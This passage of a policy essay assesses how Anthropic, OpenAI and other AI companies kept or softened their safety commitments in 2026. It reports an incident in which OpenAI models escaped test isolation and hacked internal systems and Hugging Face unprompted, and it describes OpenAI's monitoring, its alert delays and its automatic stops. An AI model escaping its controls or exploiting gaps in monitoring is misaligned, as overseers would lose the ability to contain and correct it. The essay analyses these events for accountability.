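Investors didn't seem to mind the change. Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars that week in the largest share offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It probably couldn't have raised so much if many customers had left over the policy. It might have raised even more with the promise intact, but the difference can't have been anywhere near the cost of a long pause.

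The staff's position is less clear. Anthropic acknowledged in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that, by September, many employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter calling for AI companies to coordinate on slowing down. The signers evidently wanted more restraint than the market was producing, but the letter was about the whole industry, and signing it is a much weaker step than resigning over version 3.0.

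Anthropic faced a small penalty for dropping the best-known promise in the industry, and people elsewhere learn from that. Many companies based their own policies on Anthropic's. A manager at one of them who wonders what would happen if her employer abandoned its limits can now look at Anthropic, which went on to hold a record share offering.

### The threshold arrives

In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. On 5 November, the evaluators at METR published the results of an investigation inside the company. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part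 in the investigation, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which concluded from the public evidence that the company had crossed it.

On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't reached the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this conclusion rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

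These events give Karnofsky some support. When meeting its most important threshold did not require a pause, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, instead of waiting for a model that left no doubt. But it did so only after outsiders with unusual access had suggested that it might be late, and while it was legally obliged to tell investors about risks. It is impossible to say which of these three factors mattered most.

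The old policy would have required safeguards stronger than ASL-3 for a model at this threshold, and Anthropic would have had to pause if they weren't ready. The current policy requires the company to pursue the goals on its roadmap and get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. So the promise to pause would probably have taken effect at about this time, or as soon as the next model confirmed the forecast.

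### Had Anthropic learned something?

The timing of version 3.0 does badly on the tests for telling learning from softness. Anthropic said that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and this was true for ASL-4 as a whole. But it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that its models had reached it. If METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic also withdrew the promise less than five months before reaching the higher threshold, and AI companies can usually see further ahead than that.

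Anthropic had new evidence when it relaxed its promise, but none of it showed that its models were safer than it had feared, which would have been a good reason to relax it. It had learned that it couldn't tell how dangerous its models were, that strong security was very hard, and that governments weren't going to help. The first of these is if anything a reason for more caution. The other two made the promise harder to keep, which may justify a change. In Anthropic's favour, not all of its changes have loosened its limits. It added thresholds in version 2.1 and gave up some control in version 3.2.

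Anthropic's board has to approve revisions to the policy, which is slower than letting one executive decide. But a company's board has reason to prefer a policy that lets the company keep selling its products.

The replacement is much less demanding than the promise was. Writing a risk report several times a year takes a lot of skilled work, and publishing it can be embarrassing, but an open-ended halt in training would be a far greater burden. Williams and Freund think the added openness makes up for part of what the company removed, and that seems right as a judgment of the policy's value to the public. But the switch to a lighter obligation is evidence against the company's motives.

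Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause. If rivals made Anthropic's safeguards pointless, the company could lower them, provided it made the case for regulation to the American government. To use the clause, it would have had to wait until a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protections, and defend that judgment in public. It could rewrite the policy without doing either. Williams and Freund reasonably argue that the clause would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. But employees who had planned around the clause learned that the company might rewrite the policy instead of meeting the clause's conditions.

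On balance, version 3.0 looks more like an early waiver of the promise to pause than a change based on something Anthropic learned about risk. That doesn't make Anthropic's reasons insincere or the decision wrong, since a lender who pays to finish a bad project also has good reasons.

### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment "than we had at that time" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied by January. The company had also paused the general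 release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

More than a hundred technical employees at Anthropic moved from improving models to working on safeguards, alignment and security, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

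Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The two claims are compatible, because a company can lose weeks of its lead in products while its researchers go on improving their methods with existing models. Amodei said that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

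The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic applied it to every new model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

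Some critics think any delay on this scale misses the point. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström multiplies 14 days by six more generations of models and gets 84 days, which he considers a feeble offer from someone who could stop altogether. Amodei's answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is that he believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is also a kind of promise, but the only thing that would trigger it is a change in what the company's leaders believe.

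Readers on the forum LessWrong wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that an insider would expose a sham after such a public announcement. The second argument has some force, since thousands of people work there, but a delay that happened to suit the schedule wouldn't be a sham, so insiders might have nothing to expose.

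The delay seems at first to count against the theory of soft limits. Anthropic delayed even though it had no obligation to stop, its rivals were close, and it had just sold shares to the public. A company that was only waiting for an excuse to go ahead wouldn't have delayed under those conditions.

But the theory's main prediction is about preparation, and the delay fits that prediction fairly well. When it was time to train the next model, Anthropic's security and alignment didn't meet the standard its own leaders wanted. Eighteen months earlier, with the promise in force, its ASL-3 safeguards were ready on time, apart from the change about insiders. Two cases can't establish much, especially since the later safeguards are harder to build.

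The cost of the delay also matters. In the Alder example, going ahead unready cost the company 25 and stopping cost 100. If stopping cost only 20, Alder would stop without any promise. It also wouldn't hire the safeguards team, because a 40-point cut in the chance of losing 20 is worth 8, and the team costs 20. So a company that loses little from a delay will tend to be unprepared and then stop voluntarily, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

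This delay seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Research continued, and Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. The essay contained other news, so the rise may not have been a response to the delay, but investors plainly didn't punish Anthropic for it. It remains unknown what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing six months to a rival, which is the case the old promise was meant for.

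A voluntary delay is also hard to prepare for, because people can't predict it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September, after some earlier temporary slowdowns, that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Nobody at Anthropic could have hired engineers in the spring to avoid a delay that its leaders hadn't yet thought of. They may do so next year if this delay has convinced them that the leadership is willing to stop. A delay that the company never promised could therefore do more to make the next limit hold than a promise that nobody had seen it keep.

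The 14-day wait is closer to a proper limit, because staff know about it in advance and can count the days. Its weak point is the trigger, since someone at Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier. The company also calls the wait an experiment. Amodei says he hopes to formalise such steps over time, but two days after his essay the policy in force was still the version from July.

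## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest threshold?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any model had clearly required a pause. OpenAI still had a rule for its highest threshold when its model Astra reached that threshold in the summer of 2026, so Astra's case is the closest thing so far to a direct test of a self-imposed limit.

### The rule before Astra

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical, once for the model alone and once for the model with its safeguards. It could continue developing a model only if the second rating was high or lower, and release it only if that rating was medium or lower. If a model alone was rated critical, its safeguards therefore had to lower the rating by one level before OpenAI could make the model more capable, and by two before OpenAI could release it. OpenAI could still work on making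 the model safer.

The 2023 document describes a hypothetical case quite close to what later happened. In it, staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. OpenAI stops the training until it has safeguards that lower the risk to High, and outside auditors confirm the reduction before the model reaches Critical.

The April 2025 version dropped the double rating and changed most of what followed from it.

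| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets by itself | The same, except that "all software" becomes "many" well-defended critical systems |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
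| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Risk that the model acts on its own | "Dependable evidence" that it won't start Critical-level tasks unless told to | Safeguards against a misaligned model, with examples for the High level only |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, as often as OpenAI's advisory group decides | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

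The new development rule was easier to satisfy. The 2023 version would have halted development until the safeguards worked, whereas the 2025 version halts it until OpenAI has written down what the safeguards should be, and OpenAI decides how long that takes. The 2025 version also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written plan isn't enough to continue. But its appendix describes safeguards only for the High level, so nobody outside the company could have checked a Critical model against a published Critical standard.

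Some of the changes were improvements. In 2023, OpenAI planned to measure its safeguards by running the same dangerous-capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. A model that has learned to refuse will score low on these tests, even if a determined attacker could easily get round the refusals. OpenAI called this approach flawed and decided to assess each safeguard directly. The new definition of Critical was also stricter, because it covered a model that can break into many well-defended systems, which is much easier to build than one that can break into everything.

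*AI Lab Watch*, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, made a similar assessment at the time. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and the attention to misaligned models inside the company much better than before. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it needed to be that a safeguard worked.

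OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. Sixteen months later, it hadn't updated the framework.

### What happened in July and August

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the tests. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

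Astra had no part in the incident. But on 7 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading company had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

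OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

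The company also described new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The activity could therefore continue for up to an hour, which is a long time if the model is as good at hacking as OpenAI suspected.

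OpenAI put the cost of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) being monitored. For example, if a set of tests used $50 million of computing, monitoring them would cost about $10 million more. The percentage applies only to the monitored computing, although some press reports made it sound like a fifth of everything OpenAI spends on computing. The cost is still large. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass it directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

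In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, because it needed an approach that went beyond the existing one.

### From Critical to release

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It similarly attacked an operating system, going from an ordinary user's account to full control. In a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it also found and used two more that nobody had known about.

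OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The company had taken 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to this judgment, and had restarted the large training run four days before the announcement.

To support its decision, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, though other layers of protection might catch some of those. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets placed around an extremely hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

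The 2023 framework called for this kind of evidence that a model won't start an attack on its own initiative. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it in a simulation and judged the outcome. A model that behaves well in the situation its developers have just learned to worry about could also still behave badly in another.

OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then widen access to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that the restrictions would also hinder companies and agencies trying to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI warned ordinary users that its monitors would sometimes interrupt harmless work.

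OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an addendum dated 26 October to the model's system card (the report on its tests and safeguards), so the release came less than eight weeks after the Critical rating. On 5 November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity. That could be the wider access for defenders that OpenAI had promised, so it doesn't by itself show that the company had dropped the restrictions.

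Interruptions to training continued after August. News reports in late September described a further pause, and on 23 October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was still explaining how frontier training would resume with stronger defences. By November, OpenAI was training its models in systems with no internet connection. It could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds isn't directly comparable with the two half-hours in August, which were mostly for noticing a problem and deciding what to do. But a model that reached the internet would now set off an automatic stop.

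### Where is the new framework?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version is still the latest available. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but its list of safety publications for October and early November doesn't include one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May, is separate from the rewrite. It explains how the company meets its legal duties and describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

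For now, the old requirements can be compared only with what OpenAI has said and done since August. Its development practice has become stricter than the 2025 text in some ways. OpenAI now thinks it should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, whereas the 2025 rule for development applied in full only at Critical. It says it aspires to turn these documents into "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear companies have to make. OpenAI also now requires monitoring and isolation, which the 2025 framework mentioned only as examples of what might help.

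OpenAI's release practice is harder to compare. The 2025 rule required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards did. The 2023 rule allowed release only if the model's risk with safeguards was medium or lower. Medium roughly meant that the model made skilled attackers a few times more productive but couldn't produce valuable attacks by itself. OpenAI never had to show that the model met this limit, though it might have been able to, particularly because the 2023 framework let it count restricted access as a safeguard.

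OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. The imaginary case from 2023 went further. Before training continued, auditors were supposed to confirm that the safeguards had lowered the risk.

OpenAI could drop any of the practices described since August without revising its framework, because it announced them in blog posts and the framework doesn't contain them.

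### Did the threshold work?

The case that OpenAI kept to its own limits is fairly strong. It acted when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. It delayed an important model in a close race, paid for a lot of monitoring, and held back some of the functions that business customers would probably have valued most.

OpenAI also rated its own model, Astra, Critical when it had good reasons to avoid that rating, and its published test results support the rating. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's argument that the threat of a pause makes staff reluctant to find that a model has crossed a threshold. The evidence would be stronger if a Critical rating had forced OpenAI to stop for six months. But the framework let the company end the halt by specifying new safeguards, so admitting that Astra was Critical had much milder consequences than it might have.

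On the other reading, the limit was soft. The framework prescribes a "halt" at Critical, but OpenAI only slowed down. It stopped only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new controls, and continued smaller training runs. Eleven days after the rules began to matter, it announced that it was rewriting them, and it then released the model before the new rules were ready. Despite the expense, OpenAI's own policy never prevented it from doing something it had decided to do.

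OpenAI has a decent answer to the first of these points. On 7 August it didn't yet know that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September, when it did, it had described the safeguards it considered necessary. On that view, it never had to halt and there was no breach. But this also means the rule required little. A company can follow the 2025 framework throughout while suspecting that a model is Critical, continuing to work on it under better security, writing down what it is doing, and then confirming the rating.

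The Hugging Face incident, which happened just before, is another difficulty for the first reading. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to the incident, and it would presumably have improved its security afterwards whatever its framework required. The largest run stayed on hold because of both the incident and the threshold. The threshold therefore explains only part of what OpenAI did in August. That part seems to include pausing Astra work that didn't meet the new controls and extending monitoring from training and tests to all of Astra's work with tools. It probably also includes limiting who gets the advanced cyber functions, though after July OpenAI would likely have limited access anyway.

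### What OpenAI had prepared

The theory of soft limits mainly concerns what people do before they reach a threshold, and OpenAI's record on that is mixed.

OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and says it improved its safeguards against misuse with every launch afterwards. By August it could build on those existing safeguards, which helps explain how it could be ready to release Astra in under a month.

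The Critical threshold also requires protection during development, and OpenAI was much less prepared for that. It had no published standard for such protection. Its monitoring covered widespread internal use of its best models and its main training runs, which it thought were the riskiest, but left out some of the tests and training in which models could use tools. Some of its research systems needed extensive rebuilding, which OpenAI said "incurred great cost and delays".

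That is what one would expect if staff believed that the Critical rule would be relaxed when a model reached it, but they may instead have thought that no model would reach it so soon. A team that expects a threshold to be years away won't prepare for it even if the limit is certain to be enforced, and Pachocki's admission that OpenAI had underestimated its model fits this explanation well. But this doesn't completely excuse OpenAI, because its framework says that it will start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and the High rating in February was a fairly clear warning that Critical was next.

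Like Anthropic in November, OpenAI found that its protections weren't good enough for the model it was about to build, and it stopped for a matter of weeks. Alder would do the same if stopping meant giving up little.

### Was OpenAI learning?

The five questions for telling learning from softness give different answers for OpenAI's two revisions.

The 2025 revision was quite well timed, because OpenAI had no model near Critical. The second revision came very late. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so it would be unfair to accuse it of inventing the idea of a rewrite when the rule became inconvenient. But it had sixteen months to write one without pressure, and it is now writing rules for Critical models while selling those models.

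Both revisions rest partly on new evidence. By 2025, OpenAI had found a flaw in how it tested safeguards. That explains why it changed the method, but not why a halt should end once the company has specified a standard. In 2026, it learned that a model can do serious harm during testing, before release. This was evidence of greater danger, and so far OpenAI has responded with more protection, which a company looking for an excuse to relax would have been unlikely to do.

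OpenAI's worst result is on who approves the changes. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, can decide without the group, and also decides on releases. The board can reverse a decision, but there is no public sign that it considered reversing this one. None of these arrangements improved between 2023 and 2025.

OpenAI does better when judged on whether it replaced what it removed with something equally costly. The 2025 revision removed a fixed standard and added mostly paperwork. Since August 2026, the company has paid for monitoring and isolated training systems and accepted slower releases, which together may well cost more than following the old rule would have. But OpenAI chose these measures and could drop them when the memory of July fades.

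In its August and September posts, OpenAI didn't use the escape clause about rivals that it had written in advance, which is to its credit in such a close race. It may not have needed to, because a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is flexible enough that a company can usually meet it without an exception.

Judging by these answers, OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows more signs of learning than its rules do. The limit probably made OpenAI more careful with Astra, though mostly after the threshold was reached, and a recent scare also contributed. It is much less clear that the limit could have stopped a release that OpenAI's leaders wanted.

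### What would settle it

Several facts that OpenAI already has would help decide between the two readings. One is when, before 7 August, it had planned to release Astra. If the plan was for September, the threshold delayed the model by very little, and most of the safeguards work fitted into time OpenAI would have spent anyway. If the plan was for early August, the company held the model back for much of the summer.

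It would also help to know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. If it asked for more time and the leadership went ahead regardless, the limit did not constrain the company. The limit worked if the group set conditions in August that nobody was sure Astra could meet, and the company waited until Astra met them. Standards that OpenAI wrote before it saw how Astra's safeguards performed would be much more convincing than standards it wrote afterwards. The embedded evaluators whom OpenAI agreed to admit in November may be able to establish what the group recommended and when the standards were written, if the company lets them see the records.

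Budgets from before July would be better evidence of expectations than anything that came later. If a team at OpenAI asked in the spring for people and computing power to prepare for a Critical model, and got them, then the threshold was influencing the company before a model reached it. If the team was told that this could wait, it would help to know whether that was because Critical seemed far off or because nobody thought the rule would delay a launch.

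When the new framework comes out, it will show whether OpenAI has fitted its rule to the Astra release. OpenAI will have done so if it describes roughly what it did with Astra and calls that sufficient. It could instead write its current practices into the framework, with a published Critical standard and a halt that lasts until someone outside the company agrees that the standard has been met.

The most useful evidence would be a second case without an incident like the one in July. The framework has another Critical threshold, for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI would again have to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. That would be harder to accept than the cybersecurity halt, because OpenAI can withhold a model's hacking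 functions from customers and still sell the rest, while the whole value of a model that speeds up research comes from using it inside the company.

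## How well have AI companies kept their other safety commitments?

Besides Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's Critical threshold, AI companies have made promises to governments, set themselves deadlines and pledged resources to safety research. Some of these promises came due on a fixed date, which makes them easier to check.

### What sixteen companies did about their promises to the White House

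In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing models before release, protecting the weights of unreleased models, rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

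*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the promises, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. For example, the promise to protect weights became three questions, about securing the weights, detecting insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Vague wording in the promises caused much of the disagreement.

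The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched how the first group already did business. If so, part of the gap has little to do with companies' efforts to keep their promises.

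Companies did best on labelling, with an average of 92%, but half of them got full marks automatically because they don't make models that produce images or sound. The other half averaged 84%, which was still better than the result for any other promise. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. For protecting weights it was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.)

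All sixteen companies had described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. So the companies kept their promises best when doing so also helped sales, and less well when it was expensive and hard for customers to see.

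Scoring companies on what they publish can make them look worse than they are. They had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, so some may have kept their other commitments without saying so. This is especially likely for the security of model weights, since describing the protections in detail might help a thief.

The scoring can also make companies look better, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. A year after the first promises, *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models (*AI companies are falling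 short on their promises to the White House*). By the end of 2024, OpenAI had the point for including AI systems in the scheme, so either it had changed the scheme or the researchers read the promise more generously.

The study can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because a company gets the same point for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a promise, which would be much more useful than a list of their good practices.

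### Who met the Seoul deadline

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are easier to judge because every signatory promised the same thing, to publish a safety policy by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

Several companies finished their policies at the last moment. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI were releasing policies and that Google DeepMind was updating its own. By March, METR's list included policies from twelve of the twenty signatories, with xAI's marked as a draft.

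The deadline probably made a difference, since five companies are unlikely to have published their first policies at about the same time by coincidence. But METR counted the same twelve companies in December 2025, so none of the missing companies had published one in nine months. Once the date had passed without consequences, they had little reason to hurry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework.

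The signatories also promised to halt both development and release if a risk stayed too high, but many of their policies cover only part of that promise. In METR's December survey, Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development. Magic and NVIDIA had the reverse, and Cohere had neither. Only six of the twenty signatories had put both halves of the promise in writing: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

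Four of those six companies have since weakened that commitment, or had already begun to. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The other two, Microsoft and G42, don't make the most capable models, so they are probably the least likely to reach the point where they would have to halt.

Soon after the deadline, a watchdog called The Midas Project reported that most signatories, including Meta, had not fully kept the promise, although Meta had published a policy on time (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

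### A promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, over four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it promised.

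OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer he restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This wording covers much more than the original pledge, which was for research on a problem that nobody had solved. "Safety efforts" could include the filters and monitoring that OpenAI needs to run its products.

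The first version has also become easier to keep. If OpenAI's computing power has grown tenfold since 2023, for example, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time. But it didn't carry out the promise while the team existed, and the people who had planned their research around it had to work without the promised computing power.

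Outsiders can't easily check either version, because the companies don't usually publish how they divide their computing power. A promise of resources is therefore harder to check than a promise to publish a document, since anyone can see whether a document exists.

### Promises that companies carried out late

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a draft policy to the Paris summit and set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final one. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported The Midas Project's finding that the date had passed without it. xAI published the full policy on 20 August, more than three months late by its own timetable and six months late by the one agreed in Seoul.

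In its best-known reporting delay, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, until about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

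Google had a fair reason to call the release experimental, since companies often learn from trial releases. But the public could already use the model, and a promise to report on every important release is worth less if the company can exempt a release by calling it experimental. The three-week delay probably did little harm. Its effect on Google's staff may matter more, because they could see that a launch didn't have to wait for the report.

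By late 2026, Google's reporting looked better. The company began giving a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), also from October, assesses the model against the thresholds in Google's framework and includes sections on independent external testing.

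Governments' access to models before release has also improved slowly. In 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 without first letting the British government's testers examine it, and its co-founder Jack Clark said such testing was a nice idea but very hard to do. Two years later, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the American government access to their models before release for national security tests, according to X-Risk Daily's *Microsoft, Google and xAI grant US government pre-deployment access to AI models* (2026).

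### Disputes about what a rule required

In two cases from February 2026, a company said it had followed its policy and its critics said it hadn't. Gallagher describes both for The Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that this rating required safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It replied that the standard's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler both concluded that the wording wasn't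 ambiguous.

A company may sincerely find that it worded a rule more broadly than it intended. But OpenAI settled the question in its own favour, and its interpretation made the requirement depend on something it couldn't measure well. The case is also relevant to how prepared OpenAI was for Astra. The disputed safeguards were meant to protect against a misaligned model, and OpenAI had to improve this kind of protection in a hurry that summer.

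The other dispute was over Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety tests when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further tests and found Deep Think safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this release as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

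If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept the substance of its promise without showing it. Two months later, in April, Google DeepMind published a revised rule. An improvement in performance now requires a full new assessment only if the company also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. This is sensible for an update that makes a model better at, say, chess problems, but it also means that Google could now release something like the Deep Think update without a full assessment and clearly be within its rules.

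### Revising a limit before it binds

In its August 2025 policy, xAI (2025) set numerical limits for releasing a model, which few companies had done. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions from a restricted set on biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The limit on dishonesty was lenient, but outsiders could check whether a model met it.

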